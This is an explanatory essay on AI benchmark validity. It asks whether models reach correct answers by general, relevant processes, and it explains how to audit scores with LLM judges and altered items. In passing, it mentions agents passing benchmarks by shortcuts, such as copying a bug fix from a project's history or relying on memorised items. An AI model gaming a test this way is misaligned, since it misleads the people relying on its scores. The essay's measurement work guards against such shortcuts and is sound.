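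Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including likely answers, and later layers select from them. The final answer might also appear early because the model directly associates it with words in the question. The study used questions that the models answered correctly and for which they knew every separate fact, but that doesn't rule out such associations. If a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can combine four facts, a correct answer that began as a likely guess would overstate that ability.

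### Two-hop questions without the associations

Researchers can exclude direct associations by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking them questions that required two of those facts. Since no earlier text could have linked the first item to the last, a correct answer would have to come from combining the facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was real.

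Models may still be able to combine two real facts, because they may store facts learned in a short period of extra training differently from facts that appeared many times in ordinary text. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, therefore used real facts that rarely occur together. For example, one question asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

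The models had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. The table shows results for two newer models, with and without the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question.

| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop, with numbers | Three-hop | Three-hop, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
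| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The added numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute.

Google doesn't allow users to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected, which would make the model's scores too high. The results also provide no evidence about the circuits involved. They do show that failures to combine facts in models from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how newer models perform, although every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

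Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, tested unwritten reasoning in another way. In a typical item, the model must complete an unrelated task, responding in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English otherwise. It therefore has to make the comparison before it writes its first word. GPT-4.5 responded in the right language on about 75% of 4,000 items, the best result among 18 models.

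In the main test, the right language was never English. To check that models weren't just treating certain phrases as a cue to switch language, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed the items so that English was always right. The models averaged 86.5%. But a model that always responded in English would score 100% on the reversed items, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers accept that they can't rule out heuristics. Tracing the circuits behind the choice of language would be a more direct test.

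### One mechanism, valid and invalid conclusions

Even a well-understood circuit may not perform the skill that a benchmark is named for. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue this in *Position* about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Their argument rests on two circuits that other researchers had already found in such models. One picks the name that has appeared only once in a passage, and the other repeats the words that followed a name when it last appeared.

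A base model with only these two circuits would complete the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," with "Sam made dinner", because Sam is the name that has appeared only once and "made dinner" followed it. This conclusion is logically valid. If the second sentence were "Sam made dinner" instead, the same circuits would produce "Ann had lunch", which is invalid because Sam might have made dinner for some other reason.

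Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 pairs of such prompts. Most models usually gave the predicted conclusion for both the valid and the invalid form. They would have scored high for logical reasoning on a benchmark with only the valid form, and a researcher who traced their circuits might have described those circuits as the mechanism of that reasoning. Testing the invalid form as well reveals the problem without access to activations.

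The outputs in the experiment are consistent with the two circuits, but Chan and colleagues did not trace the computation in the 13 models, so the experiment does not show that those circuits produced the outputs. They also limit their argument to base models. A model that developers have trained to answer correctly might use other mechanisms. It may not use the bag of heuristics, for example, which Nikankin and colleagues found in models without such training. This concern applies less to the Dallas circuit, because researchers have found it in models that follow instructions.

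The valid and invalid prompts also suggest how benchmark makers could use interpretability. They could use a proposed mechanism to predict where a model will fail, then add items on which the mechanism and the intended skill lead to different answers. These might be addition problems with longer numbers, or two-hop questions that combine facts unlikely to appear together in any text.

### How much of a model can researchers explain?

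The arithmetic circuits come mostly from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Larger models may learn other methods. The prompts were also short (four tokens each in Nikankin and colleagues' study), and many benchmark items are far longer.

Attribution graphs also give only a partial account of a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model did. The graphs include error terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied the opposite of "small", one crucial step seemed to work by changing where attention heads attended, which the graph couldn't show. A model may therefore have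 used a shortcut that doesn't appear in its graph.

Reasoning models are harder still to study with attribution graphs, because each graph explains why the model produced one token, and a long solution contains thousands. Researchers can run probes along a whole trace, as they did to find early answers in DeepSeek-R1, but the probes don't show how the model computed those answers. Tracing a few important steps is more practical, such as the point where a model first states a key result without deriving it.

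## Must models solve items as humans do?

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95, but few people would use its method. Whether the method matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the answer. Validity is a property of a score's interpretation, so two people who interpret the same score differently may need different evidence about the process behind it.

### Three claims from one score

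Suppose a benchmark has 500 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a model gets 490 right. People might use this score to support any of three claims.

| Claim | On the addition benchmark | Process evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes these items | It gave the right answer to 490 of these 500 sums. | None |
| The model will do well on similar work | It will add up the prices on invoices correctly. | Enough to show that its method also works on the invoices |
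| The model has the ability that people use here | It can add, as a pupil can. | Depends on what "the ability" means |

The third claim is ambiguous because "the ability to add" could mean being able to find the sum of any two numbers, or it could mean the method taught in schools, with carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to lack the school method, but this doesn't show that it can't add. People arguing about whether models "really" reason often confuse an ability with the way humans exercise it.

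Lin also says that the evidence needed depends on the claim. Psychologists who use a model to label texts mainly have to show that its labels are accurate and don't change with trivial rewording. If they claim that the model explains human thinking, they have to show that its internal processes are informative about human ones.

### A machine that only looks things up

A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would score 100% on the addition benchmark, but most people wouldn't say it can add. The philosopher Ned Block based an argument on a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

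Block's machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that someone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every one in which at least one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and outputs its next sentence. It repeats this after each new remark, matching the whole conversation so far.

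The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. To show that this fits the ordinary idea of intelligence, he describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until someone discovers his method. Similarly, a coding agent that copies a bug fix from the project's history may look skilled until someone checks where the fix came from.

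Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the programmers would need replies for 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, different conversations. A real model that copes with a wide range of new items therefore can't be relying only on stored answers. But a model needs only 500 stored answers for a benchmark with 500 items, so Block's argument matters in practice when the model may have seen the items before.

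*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a good enough behavioural test should be able to expose the machine, whereas if Block is right, testers might have to examine how it works inside. The disagreement matters less for ordinary benchmarks, where new items would reveal most uses of stored answers.

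Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose minds work differently. One species might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical language. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. He rules out intelligence in a machine that only looks up prepared replies, but leaves other processes open. He admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that this machine lacks. This is a serious gap for testers, because most models fall between the lookup table and the Martians.

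### When a model substitutes another process

Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where a model produces its output by a different process from the one the score's interpretation assumes. For example, Strachan and colleagues gave models a faux pas test, with stories in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2-70B did better than both people and GPT-4, although it did poorly on most other tests of reasoning about what people know and think. It did well because it tended to conclude that characters didn't know things, whatever the story. When the researchers added stories implying that a character did know, the model did not adjust its answers.

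The substitute process in the faux pas test gave wrong answers once the stories changed, so better items were enough to reveal it. That wouldn't work for a questionnaire on anxiety, because a model might agree that it feels anxious in social situations however researchers word the question, and consistent answers are not evidence of a feeling. Lin argues that human anxiety presupposes things such as a persistent self and a body that can be harmed, which nobody has established in current language models.

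Substitution isn't a flaw in every test. A pocket calculator uses binary circuits instead of decimal carrying, and its sums are still right. Lin's description of the substitute process as next-token prediction is too broad to be useful, because it covers both a model that gets from Dallas to Austin by retrieving Texas and one that has only linked the two cities' names. To show that a substitution undermines a score, testers have to describe the process precisely enough to predict where it will fail.

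### Equal outputs and equal processes

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, distinguish three ways in which two systems can be equivalent:

- **Weak equivalence:** they produce the same outputs.
- **Strong equivalence:** they also share seven features of the problem-solving process.
- **Hard equivalence:** they use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

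The seven features are trying and revising solutions, returning to a problem over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, judging which problems are worth solving, answering to others, and being changed by the work. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in a honeybee swarm choosing a nest site. They reject hard equivalence as a goal for AI, because a language model is unlikely to use the brain's algorithm and doesn't need to.

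Their example of weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the task's instructions or make them misleading, which suggests it isn't using what the instructions mean. Centaur could still be useful for forecasting choices in similar experiments, but its accuracy is weak evidence about how people choose.

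The example supports the claim that equal outputs don't imply equal processes. Richardson and colleagues go further and argue that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising. This seems too narrow, since an accountant who gets a sum right at the first attempt has neither failed nor revised. The seven features suit long research projects better than short test items. Their proposed scale could also rank a solver with a worse answer above one with a better answer for going through more of the process. That may be reasonable for a study of how people learn, but not for a benchmark of correct addition.

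The "process audits" proposed in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* are more useful to testers. In one, the tester gives the solver a problem with too little information for a single answer and checks whether the solver notices. In another, the tester disputes the solver's answer partway through and checks whether the solver engages with the objection or just gives in. People and models can take the same tests. But the paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether these audits predict anything about later work.

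### Does reasoning require exact rules?

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, make a stricter demand. They define reasoning as a process of selecting rules and applying them to existing beliefs and new evidence. In simplified form, each step is

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁),

where Bₜ stands for the current beliefs, Eₜ₊₁ for the evidence after any new information arrives, and r for a rule that the reasoner has. On the fraction item, the beliefs might be that 2/5 is 4/10 and 1/2 is 5/10. The rule for adding fractions with the same denominator then gives 9/10.

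Lawrence and Maasch require a system to apply its rules exactly every time, but it may learn those rules from data, and they don't have to be human ones. The "process validity" in the paper's subtitle refers to this exactness, not to how well evidence supports a score. A "reasoning zombie" writes text that looks like reasoning but has no such process behind it. Lawrence and Maasch don't say whether today's reasoning models meet the standard.

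The definition is both too strict and too loose. A pupil who usually carries correctly but sometimes forgets isn't applying the rule exactly, but most teachers would say the pupil is reasoning. Block's machine, however, seems to qualify as a reasoner. Its evidence is the judge's latest remark, and its rule is to find a matching conversation and output the next sentence, which it does exactly every time. To exclude it, a tester has to specify which rules count, which the definition doesn't do.

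Lawrence and Maasch's practical advice is easier to accept. They ask researchers to define the kind of reasoning they are studying before measuring it, and to justify the benchmark by that definition. They also concede that a good imitation of reasoning is sometimes enough. In their view, the process matters most when conditions change, events are rare, someone is trying to fool the system, or mistakes are dangerous.

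### The case against a human standard

Different processes can produce the same ability. In chess, for example, a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s by brute-force search through possible moves. No person plays that way, but it would be odd to conclude that the computer was bad at chess.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in the evaluation of language models. One is to overlook that a factor unrelated to an ability, such as a limit on output length, can prevent a model from showing that ability. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's method just because it differs from the human one.

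Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that poor performance can hide competence. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows, which require no skilled hand movements from them, they look longer at objects that seem to float. Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, or adapt the task to each.

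This could become an excuse for any failure, since someone can always suggest another obstacle. Firestone's example of a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky shows how to avoid that. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, even with the suspected obstacle removed, which made the claim that chimpanzees lack the ability more convincing. The ConceptARC results on images call for a similar test, because models stated the intended rule for many of the grids they got wrong.

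Comparisons can also be unfair because they idealise people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic who says that a model can't add because it gets one sum in 50 wrong should find out how often people get the same sums wrong.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that imitating human reasoning can itself be reasoning. Children learn many ways of reasoning by copying others, and adults often use a method without knowing why it works. Kempt and Lavie think it is useful to ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level", not whether it is "human-like". They concede that imitated reasoning is brittle and prone to mistakes that common sense would prevent.

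Kempt and Lavie say that reasoning, as an ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, can be "purely behavioral". Block's machine is a counterexample, since it behaves excellently without reasoning. The words "one's own" might exclude the machine, but then behaviour alone is no longer enough to establish reasoning. Their argument works better with a distinction between copying an answer and copying a method. A child who copies the answer 95 from a neighbour has learned nothing about addition, but a child who copies the neighbour's method and uses it on new numbers is adding.

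Their argument also depends on the claim that models gain information from the steps they write. This is only partly true. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The essay also mentions a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought. The dots may have helped the model compute, but they can't have been an imitation of human reasoning.

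### When the product is enough

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can judge the proof by reading it, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on how the model found it. Even Block's machine could output a correct proof.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would. As with proofs in Lean, the finished text isn't evidence of this. The published chain of thought isn't strong evidence either, since OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. But the theorem can be correct even if Bubeck is wrong. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structure. Nobody knows exactly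 what statistical patterns it uses, she says, but its predictions seem to work.

One proof supports only the claim that the model solved this problem. Someone planning to use the model for research would also want to know how often it would solve similar problems. Repeated success on new problems would support a claim about that, and neither claim requires evidence that the model thinks like a mathematician.

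Kirgis and colleagues discuss a broader version of this view, that "a win is a win". It holds that an agent that succeeds through an unexpected shortcut has shown a capability, and that testers shouldn't dictate how it works. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses testing an agent with using it. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so testers need to know whether it would still succeed after a small change in the software or the environment.

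The reply is convincing for agents that look up answers, because a new customer's bug has no published fix to find. It is less convincing for a shortcut that will still be available at work. If an agent finds a free software library that solves the whole task, most employers would be pleased. They would care whether it used the library legally and safely, but not whether a human programmer would have written the code from scratch.

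A benchmark can also leave unclear what counts as a win. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. Those passes are not wins for someone who wants code that maintainers will accept, even if the agents found the solutions honestly. Proofs are unusual because people mostly want them to be correct, and a reader or a program can check that directly.

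### A general process that need not be human

A middle position between accepting any correct answer and demanding a human method is to require a process that is general and relevant to the skill. A process is general if it works across the full range of cases the claim covers, and relevant if its answer depends on whatever makes that answer correct, such as the two numbers being added.

Always picking the longest option isn't relevant to adding fractions, because the choice doesn't depend on the fractions. The table of 10,000 sums is relevant, but it isn't general if the claim covers adding numbers above 99. Claude's method isn't the human one, but it meets both conditions in the sums that researchers traced. Tests on other sums could show how far it extends.

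Several arguments for a process requirement lead to this middle position. Block accepts the Martians, and Richardson and colleagues accept honeybees. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which keep a psychological concept's role in a theory without assuming that a model works as people do. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

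Evidence for a general and relevant process can come from four kinds of test.

1. **Use new items from the whole range.** If a model failed on 3% of such items, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting 100 randomly chosen ones right (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 100 therefore makes a failure rate above 3% unlikely, but only within the range that the items came from.
2. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Renaming the people in a word problem should leave the answer the same.
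3. **Change what should matter.** If a story now implies that a character knows a secret, the model's answer should change too. LLaMA2-70B failed this test.
4. **Change the proposed internal step.** The answer should change to match, as it did when researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude.

Most testers can run the first three without access to a model's activations. None of the four compares the model's method with a person's.

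A human-like process would still be useful evidence, even if it isn't required. Teachers know from experience that a pupil who can carry from the units to the tens can usually learn to carry from the tens to the hundreds. If a model used the same method, testers could use some of that knowledge. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes at 100, which shows why testers have to test larger numbers directly when the method is unfamiliar.

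Under the middle position, testers must decide what is relevant, which is difficult. A doctor who recognises a common disease from two words in a case description may be using expertise, while a model that does the same may be relying on a habit of the question writer. The difference is whether those words also predict the disease in real patients. Testers can check this, but only after deciding that the benchmark is about real patients, not exam questions.

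### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of these disputes are about how models work, and experiments could settle them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that reasoning models mostly do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning. He thinks the written steps make a model more likely to retrieve a suitable continuation, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. His lab replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Bubeck thinks that earlier negative results, such as Apple's puzzle study, came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Researchers can test these explanations by repeating both experiments on newer models.

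Other disputes are about what a benchmark is for, and no experiment can settle those. The table separates them.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's method work on new items? | Fact | Testing it on new items |
| Did an unrelated obstacle cause the failure? | Fact | Removing the obstacle |
| Should a shortcut that works earn a mark? | Purpose | Stating what the score is meant to predict |
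| Does the model have to work as people do? | Purpose | Stating whether the score is meant to explain human thinking |
| Does Block's machine count as intelligent? | Meaning of a word | Defining the word, or avoiding it |

Some arguments that seem to be about purpose depend on facts. Quanta Magazine quotes Mitchell as wanting the right answer for the right reason "so you can trust these things". This assumes that a model which reaches a correct answer for the wrong reason is more likely to fail later. Testers can check this by sorting a model's correct answers by the process behind them, then giving the model a new version of each item. If it fails no more often on the items it first solved by a doubtful process than on the others, the process is a poor guide to which answers to trust, at least for items of that kind.

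## How does process evidence change a benchmark score?

Evaluators can adjust a model's benchmark score by checking how it reached its correct answers. The adjusted score, called audited accuracy, is the share of items that the model answers correctly by a process the evaluators judge acceptable. They normally estimate it from a sample, often with a fallible LLM judge.

### Writing the rules first

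Suppose a large benchmark consists of word problems like the cupcake item, in which 2½ cups of cocoa serve 4 people and the options for 60 children are 10, 15, 24 and 37.5 cups. A model answers 80% of the items correctly, and its developer claims that it can solve unfamiliar problems about proportions. If the developer claimed only that the model passes these items, no audit would be needed.

Before reading any answers, the evaluators list the processes they will accept.

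| Process on the cupcake item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 4 = 15 batches, and 15 × 2½ = 37.5 | Acceptable |
| 2½ ÷ 4 = 0.625 cups each, and 60 × 0.625 = 37.5 | Acceptable |
| Remembers the item and its answer | Unacceptable |
| Picks the only option with a decimal point | Unacceptable |
| Notes that everyone needs over half a cup, so only 37.5 is large enough | Unacceptable |

The last verdict is debatable. The estimate shows some grasp of proportion, but it wouldn't work if the options were closer together. If the evaluators chose a verdict after seeing how often the model estimates, they could push the score in the direction they wanted. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends registering the prompts, settings and analysis plan in advance for a similar reason. Model data are so easy to generate that researchers are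 tempted to keep trying until something works.

The list also needs a category for unforeseen faults. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for taking food and drink orders. Its LLM judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no suitable category for faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation of orders. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about such faults, and it scored 113 of those conversations as brand-voice failures.

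### Sampling and checking the labels

The evaluators randomly sample 200 of the model's correct answers, along with their reasoning traces. The traces are reasonable evidence here if the model needs to write out its calculations. The evaluators would rely more on altered items for questions that need only recall, and more on logs for agents.

An LLM judge flags 50 of the 200 answers, or 25%, as unacceptable. People check the judge's accuracy by labeling a separate set of correct answers without seeing its verdicts. Suppose they find 100 unacceptable answers and 100 acceptable ones. The judge flags 80 of the unacceptable answers, for a sensitivity of 0.80, and passes 95 of the acceptable ones, for a specificity of 0.95. This set must contain only correct answers, because judges miss more flaws when the answer is right.

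### Correcting for the judge's errors

Some flags are deserved and others are false alarms. If u is the true share of unacceptable answers, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of answers flagged, f, should be

f = su + (1 − c)(1 − u).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share:

u = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. In the example,

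u = (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 0.267.

The numerator subtracts the 5% of answers that the judge would flag even if all of them were acceptable. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags unacceptable answers (80%) minus the rate at which it flags acceptable ones (5%). About 26.7% of the correct answers are therefore unacceptable, and audited accuracy is 0.80 × (1 − 0.267), or about 59%.

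A different random sample would have given a different number of flags. Allowing for this gives a 95% range of about 52% to 65%. That range assumes the judge's sensitivity and specificity are exact, although they were estimated from only 200 human labels. Adding Lee and colleagues' terms for this uncertainty, but not their small-sample adjustments, widens the range to about 51% to 66%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to produce such a range. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The study redrew both figures and the sample of papers 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

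### Missed flaws

The correction makes little difference in this example because the judge's false alarms nearly cancel out the flaws it missed. The uncorrected figure would have been 60%. If the judge's sensitivity were only 0.45, the same 50 flags would imply that half of the correct answers were unacceptable, and audited accuracy would be 40%. The table shows how both cases produce 50 flags, with figures rounded.

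| In the sample of 200 correct answers | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers | 53 | 100 |
| Unacceptable and flagged | 43 | 45 |
| Unacceptable but missed | 11 | 55 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 7 | 5 |
| Audited accuracy | 59% | 40% |

The 19-point difference is larger than the sampling range, so collecting more answers would not make up for a poor estimate of sensitivity. Small errors in specificity matter too. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, audited accuracy would be 63%. But sensitivity is usually the greater concern. The nine models that Sun and colleagues tested as graders all accepted most sound solutions, but differed widely in how many flaws they caught in solutions with right answers.

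### When the correction fails

With a sensitivity of 0.25, the formula's denominator falls to 0.20 and the corrected share becomes 100%. One more flag would push the share above 100%, which is impossible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator, known as Youden's J, and treating every estimate with more caution when J is low.

When nothing is flagged, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate. In one batch of 100 conversations with the ordering agent, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. Evaluators who round negative results up to zero would report that the agent had no defects.

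Comparing models is riskier still. Suppose two models each score 80% and the judge flags 25% of each one's correct answers, but it catches 80% of the first model's flaws and only 45% of the second's. Evaluators who measured sensitivity only on the first model would report an adjusted score of 59% for both, although the second model's true adjusted score is 40%.

Fiedler found a real case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where judges marked answers as correct or incorrect. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the wrong one higher. Evaluators therefore need human labels for every model they compare, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are the same across models.

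### Wrong answers with sound working

The evaluators also sample from the 20% of items that the model got wrong. Suppose people read 100 of these answers and find sound working in 25. On the cupcake item, for example, the model might work out 37.5 cups and then give the letter of the wrong option. If the sample is typical, such cases make up 5% of the benchmark.

| | Acceptable process | Unacceptable process |
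|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59% | 21% |
| Wrong answer | 5% | 15% |

Adding the 5% to audited accuracy would hide a failure that matters to anyone who needs correct answers. Reporting it separately lets readers decide whether to count it. If the failure comes from an error in the answer key, the benchmark's makers should correct the key and the score.

Asking a question differently can sometimes show whether a wrong answer reflects a missing skill. According to Lin, GPT-4 failed the faux pas test when researchers asked whether the speaker had known a certain fact, but succeeded when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not. The model seems to have followed the story but avoided committing to an answer without near certainty.

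If an LLM judge assesses the working behind wrong answers, its error rates need to be measured separately for those answers. A judge that accepts bad working because the final answer is right may also reject good working because the final answer is wrong.

### Testing the suspected process

So far, the evaluators have only labelled text. To test whether the flagged answers came from a fragile process, they write new versions of the 200 items. For the cupcake item, they change 60 children to 48 and offer 12, 24, 30 and 37.5 cups as answer choices. The right answer is now 30, but a model that remembers the old answer or picks the only decimal will choose 37.5.

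Suppose the model solves 90% of the new versions of unflagged items it had passed, but only 40% of the new versions of flagged items it had passed. The unflagged items show whether the new versions are harder in general. The evaluators should also rerun the original items, because a model may fail an item it solved before. If it still solves nearly all the flagged originals, the drop to 40% is good evidence of a shortcut. But if it does equally well on both groups of new versions, the original 80% score may be a fair forecast of its performance on similar problems.

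Replacing cocoa with flour should leave the answer the same. Saying that one 2½-cup tin is enough for the whole picnic should change it, but a model that multiplies regardless of the wording will still answer 37.5. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend using both kinds of change and fixing the amount of computation the model may use, since a model with more attempts may find the right answer by luck. They caution that such tests don't identify the model's complete internal mechanism.

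### What published guidance asks for

Nwadike and colleagues sort claims about reasoning into three levels according to the evidence behind them.

| Level | What the evaluators report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0: outcome only | Final accuracy | How the model reached its answers |
| 1: trace present | Accuracy and untested traces | Whether the steps are sound or affected the answer |
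| 2: trace verified | Accuracy and the results of checking the steps | Whether the steps affected the answer |

Level 2 has two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of steps that pass a check, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes. If all four steps pass in one solution and three of four pass in another, the step validity rate is 87.5% and the verified solution rate is 50%. Nwadike and colleagues allow an LLM judge to check steps when no program can, but consider this weaker evidence.

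A memorized solution could pass every check at Level 2, so Nwadike and colleagues recommend an extra measure, the intervention faithfulness rate (how often changing an important step changes the answer as expected). They also ask benchmark makers to provide a program that generates new items.

In Lin's workflow, researchers who use a model only as a tool don't need response-process evidence. Lin recommends it when the model stands in for human respondents and requires it for claims that the model has a psychological property. To claim that a model works as people do, researchers also need experiments on its internal computation.

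This is the better starting point for an audit, because evaluators can use it to decide how much evidence is enough. The levels are more useful for labelling finished studies. Kim and Kim treat accuracy, traces, step checks and other measures as complementary rather than ranked. The cupcake example supports their view, since accuracy on the altered items, though only Level 0 evidence, could expose a memorised answer that had passed at Level 2.

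Nobody seems to know how often benchmark makers provide process evidence. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks, but none of the 30 categorical questions in its coding scheme covered this. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so most reports lack even the simpler part of the calculation above. The review recommends studying models' common failures, which could uncover sound working behind wrong answers but would miss correct answers that a model reached by bad working.

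### What an audit costs

An LLM judge may save less human work than it appears to. At the rate in the example, people would have to read about 375 correct answers to find 100 unacceptable ones. They could then report the share they found unacceptable, without using a judge or a correction, and audited accuracy would be between about 55% and 62%. This range is narrower than the one obtained with the judge, but it assumes that the people make no mistakes.

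A judge is worth using when evaluators can reuse the labels, such as on later samples from the same model. Reusing them for a different model saves more labeling but risks the errors that Fiedler found. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each type, then collecting more of whichever type narrows the range fastest. In one of their cases, with a weaker judge, narrowing the range to less than 10 points took about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

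For agents, evaluators can use existing logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives an example in which researchers used logs from the 40 Cybench tasks to check that an evaluation had worked as intended.

### When the traces are hidden

The company that made the model can carry out this audit, but an outsider who sees only a summary of each trace can't. The company could publish its list of acceptable processes, the judge's error rates and a sample of labelled answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* criticises benchmark documentation for offering little item-level evidence of this kind.

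Outsiders can still test a model on altered items, which requires only its answers. They can also ask the model to submit its method, for example as a short program that calculates the amount of cocoa from the number of children. Running the program with other numbers shows whether the method is general, but not whether the model would have used it unprompted. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release agents' logs alongside scores.

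Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Lin advises researchers to record the exact version and date and keep every prompt and raw output. Even with good records, outsiders who see only the answers can't tell which came from an unacceptable process. But they can report the model's accuracy on the original and altered items side by side and describe how the items differ.
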